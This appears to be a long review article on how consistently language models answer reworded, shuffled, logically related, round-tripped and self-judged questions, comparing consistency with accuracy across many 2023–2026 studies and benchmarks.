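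The relation between accuracy and consistency was U-shaped. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51, but among larger models the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of +0.79.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but they say this doesn't explain why the models that repeat their answers most are also the most often wrong. Their accuracy figures suggest that some models simply choose the same option number every time. Six models from five developers, ranging from about half a billion to 12 billion parameters, have almost identical scores on every benchmark, such as 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Random guessing would produce scores close to 25% that differ slightly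 between models, whereas models that always chose the same option number would all score exactly the share of questions for which that option is correct.

If that is what happened, these models gave perfectly consistent answers without using the question. The researchers kept the answer options in their original order so that only the wording would vary. This is a sensible control, but it also hides this behaviour. Without the six models, the negative correlation would probably be much weaker.

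The positive correlation also calls for caution, because an accurate model has to be fairly consistent, as the arithmetic of agreement showed earlier. In addition, the group of larger models contains only about eight different models, each counted once per benchmark, so the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

One reason for the lower scores on paraphrases might be that models had memorised the original questions, which have been public for years. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks than on newer ones, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was not significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also correctly answer some reworded questions that they got wrong in the original wording, which memorisation alone can't explain.

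### Shuffling the answer options

Shuffling the answer options can reveal a model that always picks the same position. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) combined this with paraphrasing. Each question has three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each wording is presented with the options in eight random orders, and a model passes a wording only if it chooses the right answer in all eight. Random guessing among four options would pass about once in 65,000 attempts.

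Choi kept the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B passed one or two of the three wordings and tested ten models on them. To score a model's consistency, Choi takes the standard deviation of its accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages this over all questions, and converts the result to a logarithmic scale. The table reverses the conversion for the mathematics questions, so a lower figure means a more consistent model.

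| Model | Accuracy | Average spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 86% | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 93% | 7 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 34% | 15 points |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 90% | 9 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 94% | 4 points |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 94% | 6 points |

Within the Llama and Mistral families, larger models were both more consistent and more accurate. The smallest Llama's result is worse than it should be, because Choi selected questions on which its answers varied. In Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly more consistent than the 30-billion one. Choi attributes this to the smaller model's training, in which it learned from stronger models. The larger model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two differ less in computation per token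 than their sizes suggest. On the general-knowledge questions, however, the larger Qwen3 model was more consistent.

Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model shows a weakness of the score. It was right on only about a third of the questions, yet it looks much steadier than the smallest Llama, which was right on almost three quarters. The score compares how often a model is right under each wording, not which answers it gives. A program that picked one of the five options at random every time would be right about 20% of the time on each wording over eight orders, and the three figures would differ only by chance. Their average spread would be 10 to 12 points, depending on the formula for the standard deviation, so the program would look about as steady as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

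Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest model on the mathematics questions, with 96% accuracy and a spread of 3 points. Claude had also written one of the three wordings, and this experiment can't show whether questions are easier for a model to answer in its own phrasing.

### Evidence that instruction tuning makes answers less stable

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) reports that larger and instruction-tuned models were more sensitive to paraphrasing, the opposite of the usual trend. The researchers asked seven older models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, to classify sentences from medical abstracts as claiming direct causation, claiming it with some hedging, describing only a correlation, or doing none of these. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the four classes for the original and reworded sentences.

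They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. It was below 0.15 for the models that had learned only to predict text. It was above 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the study counts as instruction-tuned, and above 1 for two Dolly models, which are instruction-tuned versions of Pythia models.

But the untuned models had almost no preferences to change. They gave all four classes nearly equal probabilities, and their accuracy was at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 30% and 20%, and rewording swaps them. The user would get a different answer, just as if a confident model had moved 95% of its probability from one class to another, but the KL divergence would be only 0.04 instead of about 3.8.

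Another measure in the same study reverses the ranking. When Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues checked whether a model put the four classes in the same order across paraphrases, Qwen had an average correlation above 0.7 and all the other models were below 0.2. Qwen was also the most accurate, though only at 33%. These results are little evidence about the effect of size, since Qwen was smaller than the largest untuned model. The comparison between Pythia and Dolly is more informative, because it shows that instruction tuning made the models more confident without making them more accurate, and that their confident guesses then changed with the wording.

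The study also found many errors that rewording didn't change. Depending on the model, 60–75% of the sentences received the same wrong class for most of their paraphrases. The researchers take this as a sign that the sentences are ambiguous, but the models could also have had a default answer that had little to do with the sentence.

### Open answers, other languages and images

Answers are more likely to agree by chance on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. Two random guesses among four options match 25% of the time, while two guesses at a date of birth almost never do. Matching answers to an open question are therefore stronger evidence of knowledge, unless one wrong answer is especially likely. Faghih and colleagues chose open questions partly for this reason, and cite earlier arguments that multiple-choice results can misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use.

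Open answers need a judge, however, which adds another source of error. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four judge models and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed. The TruthfulQA results cover 226 to 419 of the 511 questions, depending on the model, probably because the judges disagreed about the rest. If the missing answers were unusually vague or borderline, the true rate of inconsistency could be higher than reported.

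Translating a question changes more than rewording it does. A fact about a small town in Portugal may appear often in Portuguese training text and hardly ever in English, so a model might know it in only one language. In 2023 Qi, Fernández and Bisazza compared the facts that multilingual models recalled in different languages, using a measure of consistency designed to be independent of accuracy. Larger models recalled more facts in most languages, but they were no more consistent between languages. Those models are now old, but the finding is an exception to the idea that accuracy and self-consistency rise together.

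Even the newest models struggle with pictures, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark by Google researchers contains 544 questions easy enough for most people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four, an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The right answer can therefore differ within a family, so the exam tests whether a model applies a skill reliably, which is a broader requirement than paraphrase consistency.

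Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the other models succeeded at least once in almost every family but was consistently right in fewer than a fifth of them.

Occasional, unrelated failures would produce most of the drop from about 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Requiring consistency shows how a small failure rate adds up for someone who relies on a model many times a day, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of error.

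The top five models also succeeded at least once in every family. Their failures were scattered, and asking again or asking differently would have exposed many of them, unlike the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted on factual questions. The choice of tasks probably contributes to this difference, because when most people find a task easy, a leading model can usually do it at least some of the time.

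Kelly and colleagues wrote original questions for the exam and kept one only if at least one of five leading models from the first half of 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture, for example, will then reason from the wrong number. The exam doesn't present the same question in both words and images, though, so it doesn't measure consistency between the two.

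## Logical relations between answers

A model can pass a paraphrase test by storing one answer and repeating it, because every rewording has the same right answer. Tests of logical relations are harder to pass this way. A model that answers yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" has to answer no to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", so a model that says yes to everything fails. Other relations connect different facts, and memorising a sentence about one fact doesn't give the model the answer to a question about another.

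| Relation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of a statement and its denial is true | "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" |
| Contraposition | "If A, then B" means the same as "If not B, then not A" | If rain always makes the ground wet, then dry ground means no rain |
| Transitivity | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C | A golden retriever is a dog, and dogs are mammals, so it is a mammal |
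| Probability | An event is at least as likely as any event that guarantees it | A candidate is at least as likely to win by 1% of the vote or more as by 5% or more |

### One question in five forms

Gu and Chen wrote 350 yes-or-no questions (some with "cannot be determined" as a third option) and reformulated each in four ways. For example, one question gives the premises that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, and another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the right answer. The fourth uses the passive voice to ask whether the ground "is made wet", and is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic.

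A model passes a family only if it gets all five answers right. The last three columns of the table show how often the answer to one version was consistent with the answer to the original.

| Model | Original question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
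| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Gu and Chen's figures for single reformulations must count only whether the two answers agree, so a pair of matching errors would pass. Gu and Chen describe the figures as requiring both answers to be right, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning scores 95.4% on double negation after getting only 92.9% of the originals right, which would be impossible under that requirement.

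GPT-5.4-mini passed 60% of the families. It would have passed about 95% if it had an independent 98.9% chance of getting each version right, so rare slips alone don't explain its low score. The passive-voice control shows that new wording alone seldom changed its answers. Contrapositives changed them in about 80 families, and the model failed 139 families in all. But a passive sentence is usually shorter and more familiar than a double negation, so some of the failures may come from awkward phrasing rather than logic.

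The score for all five versions depends on an answer key, so GPT-5.4's lead over the smaller model reflects greater accuracy on the harder versions as well as greater consistency.

#### What reasoning changed

Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling it to think step by step raised its score by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without reasoning, but its results changed greatly on two kinds of question. With reasoning, it passed 94% of the families with nested negations, up from 50%, but its score on questions about the quantifiers "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%.

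With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 failed 47 families, 40 of which were about quantifiers. Excluding the quantifier families, it passed 97.7% with reasoning and 85.7% without reasoning.

All of the model's errors on the quantifier questions were answers of "cannot be determined", which it gave 119 times and the answer key always marked wrong. Some of these answers may be defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that some unicorns have horns, since there may be no unicorns, and a careful reasoner could object to any question that assumes this implication. Gu and Chen checked the labels themselves and didn't measure agreement between independent reviewers. But the model was inconsistent even if the answer key is wrong. Each of the 40 failed families had at least one of the 119 answers, so at most 19 families could have had them on all five versions. In at least 21 families,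 the model gave a definite answer to one version and answered "cannot be determined" to an equivalent one.

### Passing by not committing

Larger models can satisfy some logical rules less often than smaller ones. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve models that had been trained only to predict text, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities of single words instead of asking questions. If "dog" is a plausible next word after "A golden retriever is a", according to a model's probabilities, then "mammal" should be plausible too. The smallest Gemma 3 model satisfied such rules better than chance in 80% of cases, and the largest in only 45%. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models showed similar declines, as did the results for transitivity.

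The way an implication works may explain much of this. "If dog, then mammal" fails only when "dog" is plausible and "mammal" isn't. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the chances that a model accepts the two words, the rule holds with probability

$$1 - p_1(1-p_2)$$

A model that accepts each word half the time scores 0.75, the chance level. A model that knows little and accepts each word 10% of the time scores 0.91 and passes. A model that accepts "dog" 90% of the time and "mammal" 60% of the time scores 0.64 and fails, although it knows more about golden retrievers.

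The larger models shifted towards the more specific word. People usually write that a golden retriever is a dog, so a better predictor of text should tend to produce "dog", even if it would also classify the animal as a mammal when asked. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

One negation test pairs a statement with its denial and requires a model to treat a given word as plausible in exactly one of the two, so a model can't pass by rejecting everything. None of the twelve models tested beat chance on more than about 23% of these pairs, and model size made little difference.

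### The reversal curse

Failing to draw a conclusion is a different fault from contradicting oneself. The best-known example is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" didn't learn "B is A". They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it almost never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. The failure appeared at every model size they tried.

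GPT-4 had a similar weakness with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. When a prompt contained the fact, the model could easily reverse it, so the difficulty was in retrieving what it had learned.

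The usual explanation for the reversal curse is that training a model from left to right on text where A precedes B strengthens its prediction of B from A, but does not strengthen its prediction of A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the training signal as one-directional for this reason.

The effect still appears in training experiments. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that ordinary next-word training still gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Hiding words in the training text and making the model fill them in helped a great deal, but only if the model sometimes had to predict A. On invented celebrities, a Gemma model trained this way reached 45%, and an older type of model that reads in both directions reached 86%. There was little sign that either model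 had joined the two directions into one fact. Their internal activations looked more as if each had stored a second, separate entry.

In the leading models of early 2026, the reversal curse looks more like a problem with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them. But without reasoning, they failed on 25–33% of the facts when asked four questions about each, two in each direction. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but they picked the right answer from a list equally well in both directions. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall without it, and helped particularly with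 reversed questions.

### Forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet

Logical checks are most useful when no answer key exists. Nobody can yet grade a prediction about 2035, but anyone can see that a 70% chance of an event and a 50% chance of its opposite don't fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for systems whose answers people can't verify. They asked two OpenAI models for forecasts and counted the strong violations of four rules:

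| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Four linked forecasts obey Bayes' theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the three simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' theorem, which relates the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. Repeating identical questions suggested that randomness caused less than a fifth of the strong violations found when questions were reworded.

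Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions the program's evaluation changed by more than an eighth of its full scale. Letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A system can therefore be extremely good at a task and still sometimes contradict itself. The researchers also warn that a model that passes the checks may still have undetected faults.

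#### Measuring incoherence by betting against it

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the list to ten rules and put all violations on one scale. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a gambler could win for certain. Suppose a model gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and gives "any other result" 60%. A gambler can then sell the model two tickets, each paying $1 if its outcome happens, for 50 and 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whoever wins.

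The actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the gambler trades, which reduces the profit. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

For 0.5 and 0.6 this gives −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their *V* is higher, about 0.057, because a small change in probability has more effect on *V* near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, crossed the threshold on 58% of the negation pairs built from prediction-market questions.

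The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known to them but came after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Across models, lower violations went with better Brier scores overall, but individual rules differed widely. The last column of this table shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass:

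| Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | 50% to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| "A and B" within its possible limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
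| "A or B" within its possible limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three rules that a model breaks by answering 50% to everything are also the three that correlate best with accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, but it makes sense that following a rule is better evidence of knowledge when a model needs some knowledge to follow it.

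Part of the correlation comes from general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The combined rules correlated only slightly more strongly.

#### Newer models

The link between coherence and accuracy also appears in models from 2026. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict the next day's movement of a stock. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) Each model answered 14 questions about each stock in separate conversations. One model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise 38.3%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.7%, although the first two probabilities add up to 78.3%.

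The models' ranking by coherence closely matched their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, their accuracy was nearly the same, while the guaranteed profit against them varied by a factor of about 100. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve both scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, was the most coherent, ahead of much newer commercial models.

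Repeating the same question would not have exposed GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks made its answers less coherent. When the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, the guaranteed profit from betting against its answers rose sharply.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle sets of outcomes that exclude or contain one another, and calls this ability largely mature. The way questions are presented makes a big difference, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt.

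### Does making forecasts consistent make them more accurate?

Even if consistency and accuracy rise together, making forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey a chosen rule more closely, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or obey the other rules any better. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4. Prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong violations of the negation rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose somewhat for reworded questions and for Bayes' theorem.

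*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show that making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. In the example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong.

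Even then the total squared error goes down, because the errors change from 0 and 20 points to 5 and 15. In general, for rules like this one, moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set never increases its total squared error. But this guarantee applies to the set as a whole, and a user may care about only one question.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on a GPT-5.1-based forecaster that could search the news. They scored accuracy on the original questions but not on the related ones they had added.

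| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | all |
| A language model without special training | +4.0% | all |
| Averaging ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | about half |
| A model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | 82–90% |

Two of the methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one of them also made them less accurate. The method that improved accuracy most removed fewer violations. It used a model that read the forecaster's written reasons for all the related questions. Without those reasons, its improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain apparently came from combining the evidence behind the forecasts.

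Improving consistency by training for accuracy seems easier than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced the profit a gambler could make from its inconsistencies, although consistency was not a goal of the training. This fits the earlier point that accuracy requires some consistency.

### Coherent sets of false answers

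Logical checks require only that some possible world fits all of a model's answers, so a model can pass them with false answers. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Likewise, a model can consistently answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that Canberra is not, that the capital is on the coast and that Parliament House is in Sydney, because Australia could have chosen Sydney as its capital.

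Adding logical relations between answers makes a consistency test harder to pass by luck. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If five of the questions are the denials of the other five, only 32 of those sets are coherent, so a model that answered at random would pass about 3% of the time. But 31 of the 32 coherent sets contain false answers, and a model that always gives one of these sets will pass every time. Adding relations can rule out more of the false sets. In mathematics this may leave only the true answers, but logic alone can't settle facts about the world, such as whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra.

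Denser relations could still help, because a false answer would then have to agree with more of the model's other answers to go undetected. Suppose a question is linked to three facts, and a model gets each of them right 80% of the time, whether or not its first answer was right. A true first answer agrees with the model's answers about all three facts about 51% of the time. A false one does so at most 0.8% of the time, because the model would have to get all three wrong in ways that fit the false answer. Passing all three checks would then multiply the odds that the first answer is true by at least 64.

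That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be. A model that reasons from "the capital is Sydney" to "so Parliament House must be in Sydney" makes its second error because of the first, so the two will always agree. The reversal experiments give some reason to think that models don't automatically make their stored facts consistent with each other. If so, a model may often hold a false belief along with true ones that contradict it. But the same weakness would also make some true beliefs fail the checks.

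Andrews and Sarkar give the most direct evidence on density, though with only one model. They kept the number of questions the same but linked some sets more tightly, for example by asking about every combination needed to add up to a particular total. The tighter sets increased a gambler's winnings by about 0.001 per dollar staked for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, while winnings in the basic test were about 0.002. Tighter relations therefore made coherence harder, but they give any slightly noisy forecaster more ways to be incoherent, and the experiment didn't test whether inaccurate forecasts suffered more than accurate ones.

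A more decisive experiment would take questions that a model answers wrongly in every sample, ask it about related facts in separate conversations, and compare how often its answers contradict each other with the rate for questions it consistently answers correctly. None of these studies did this. The conversations would have to be separate because a model that sees all the related questions at once can make its answers fit each other without knowing any more about the subject.

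## Round trips and models judging their own answers

In a round-trip test on code, a model describes part of a program in plain language and then rewrites that part from its description. The tester runs the old and new code on the same inputs to see whether they do the same thing.

Suppose the code adds up `range(1, n)`, which in Python means the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. For *n* = 5 it returns 10. A model that wrongly treats the range as including *n* will describe the code as "add the whole numbers from 1 through n". When it turns this description back into code, the same error leads it to write `range(1, n)` again. Both programs return 10, so the round trip succeeds even though the description is false, since the numbers from 1 through 5 add up to 15.

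A round trip can also fail when the model understands the code perfectly. The model might describe the code as "add the numbers up to *n*", which leaves open whether to include *n*. If it then includes *n* when writing the new program, the program returns 15 and the test fails.

### Round trips through code

Allamanis and colleagues limited each description to 128 characters, so that wordy models had no advantage, and sampled three descriptions of each piece of code. In one example, the code updates a tally of recent items, but only once the list of those items is full. Google's Gemini Pro's first description explained the update accurately but left out the condition, and the code it rebuilt from that description failed. The second description included the condition, and the rebuilt code succeeded. The third description was wrong.

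The researchers compared seven models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and on a set of data-science tasks. On both, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with the share of problems the models solved in the ordinary way. Size alone doesn't explain this, because three versions of Google's PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters ranked in the same order on both measures. But the correlation doesn't show how often a description that passes the round trip is correct.

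A model can also succeed without using the description if the surrounding code makes the missing part obvious. To check this, the researchers replaced the descriptions with "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, this lowered the score of the strongest model, DeepSeek-Coder, from 40% to about 10%. The weakest model's score stayed at about 8%, so its descriptions had not helped.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a similar test, IdentityChain, a few months earlier. It starts with a written specification instead of working code. The model writes a program from the specification, describes that program, writes another program from the description, and so on for five rounds. The test compares the outputs of successive programs, including any error messages. The researchers point out that a model can pass even if its first program is wrong, as long as it preserves the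 same error throughout.

Across all 13 models in Min and colleagues' published results, the correlation between accuracy and five-round self-consistency works out at about 0.92 on HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 0.93 on MBPP, another set of Python problems. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote more correct programs than GPT-4 on HumanEvalPlus but was less self-consistent. Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is a different quality from accuracy, but the two research groups' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

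The published scores also make it possible to calculate how often wrong programs survived. One score counts every chain that stayed consistent, and another counts only those that began with a correct program, so the difference between them is the number of preserved errors. For HumanEvalPlus this gives:

| Model | First program correct | Correct programs that survived | Wrong programs that survived | Survivors that were correct |
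|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 1 billion | 11% | 33% | 7% | 38% |
| StarCoderBase, 15 billion | 27% | 30% | 13% | 46% |
| Code Llama-Instruct, 7 billion | 16% | 27% | 12% | 30% |
| Code Llama-Instruct, 13 billion | 31% | 58% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 56% | 35% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 49% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81% | 73% | 45% | 87% |

In every model, correct programs were more likely than wrong ones to survive all five rounds with their tested behaviour unchanged, so survival is evidence of correctness. But the evidence is weaker in the stronger models. The smallest model's correct programs were almost five times as likely to survive as its wrong ones, though it wrote only 18 correct programs. GPT-4's were about 1.7 times as likely, and nearly half of its wrong programs survived. On MBPP, 73% of GPT-4's wrong programs survived, compared with 86% of its correct ones. MBPP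 has only about three tests per problem, which makes it easier for two programs to match on all of them.

Greater skill alone could produce this pattern. If a model misreads a specification, it may write a coherent program that does the wrong thing. A model that is good at describing and writing code will then accurately describe and rebuild that program. The later rounds don't use the original specification, so they can't reveal the misreading.

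### Exact recovery, translation and words for probability

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) deals with vagueness by requiring a model to reverse what a program did to an input and recover the original exactly. Loosely equivalent answers don't count. Letting models reflect on their failures and try again did not solve the problem.

A good translation back into English may use different words from the original, so *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scores the quality of the returned text instead of requiring an exact match. Leading open models scored above 88 on widely used languages and below 50 on languages with little training text. The round-trip ranking of six open models had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers, which means the two rankings differed only in the order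 of one neighbouring pair.

Some loss is unavoidable when the middle step holds less information than the original. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on turning a number from 0 to 100 into a word for probability and then turning the word back into a number. Even a perfectly consistent model that used ten words, each for an equal part of the scale, would have an average error of about 2.5 points. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four models did no better than this: GPT-5.4 nano and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

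A model can have a low error on this test and still use the words incorrectly. For example, a model that wrote "unlikely" for 70% and read "unlikely" as 70% would pass, but its forecasts would mislead readers.

### Models as judges of their own work

Coding agents often write a change to a program and then review it themselves, and some training methods use a model's judgments of its own answers as a signal. A generator-evaluator test measures whether the model applies the same standard in both roles. When the judge's task is to decide whether an answer is correct, there are four possible outcomes:

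| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Consistent, and both correct | Inconsistent, and the judge is wrong |
| Answer is wrong | Consistent, and both wrong | Inconsistent, and the judge is right |

Self-review is useful only when a model rejects a wrong answer it gave, and that rejection counts as an inconsistency. A model that always agreed with itself would never find its own mistakes. High consistency makes a review more predictable but limits the mistakes it can catch.

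Li and colleagues found in 2023 that even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves between the two roles. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test using number sequences that have more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4*x* + 3, but another rule on the researchers' list gives 15 again. A model continued the sequence in one conversation and stated the rule in another. It was consistent if its rule produced its continuation.

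| Model | Correct continuations (one valid answer) | Consistent (several valid answers) | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 15% |

The original GPT-3 was too inaccurate to include, so the series starts with text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Consistency rose quickly, and between the last two models it rose much more than accuracy at continuing sequences. Asking the models to choose at random among the valid answers made little difference. But because several answers were valid, settling on one shows a stable preference rather than knowledge of a single correct answer.

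The models judged their own consistency poorly. The two older ones tended to label their rule and continuation as matching when they didn't. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three but the worst at recognising its consistency, underestimating how often its answers matched.

### The "consistency dilemma"

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat known medical mistakes. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a benchmark question, named a concept behind it, such as Bayes' rule, and then took up to 12 tests based on that question or concept.

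In two of the tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question to make a particular option correct, then tries to solve it. In four, it writes an answer and explanation of a certain kind, such as a correct answer with faulty reasoning, then judges whether the result fits that description. In the other six, it produces examples or properties of the concept and judges them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, listed several attributes of the six-yard line in a soccer stadium and then denied that the line had all of them.

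Because guessing would produce agreement on some tests more often than on others, the researchers adjust each agreement rate *C* for the rate *p* expected from guessing:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

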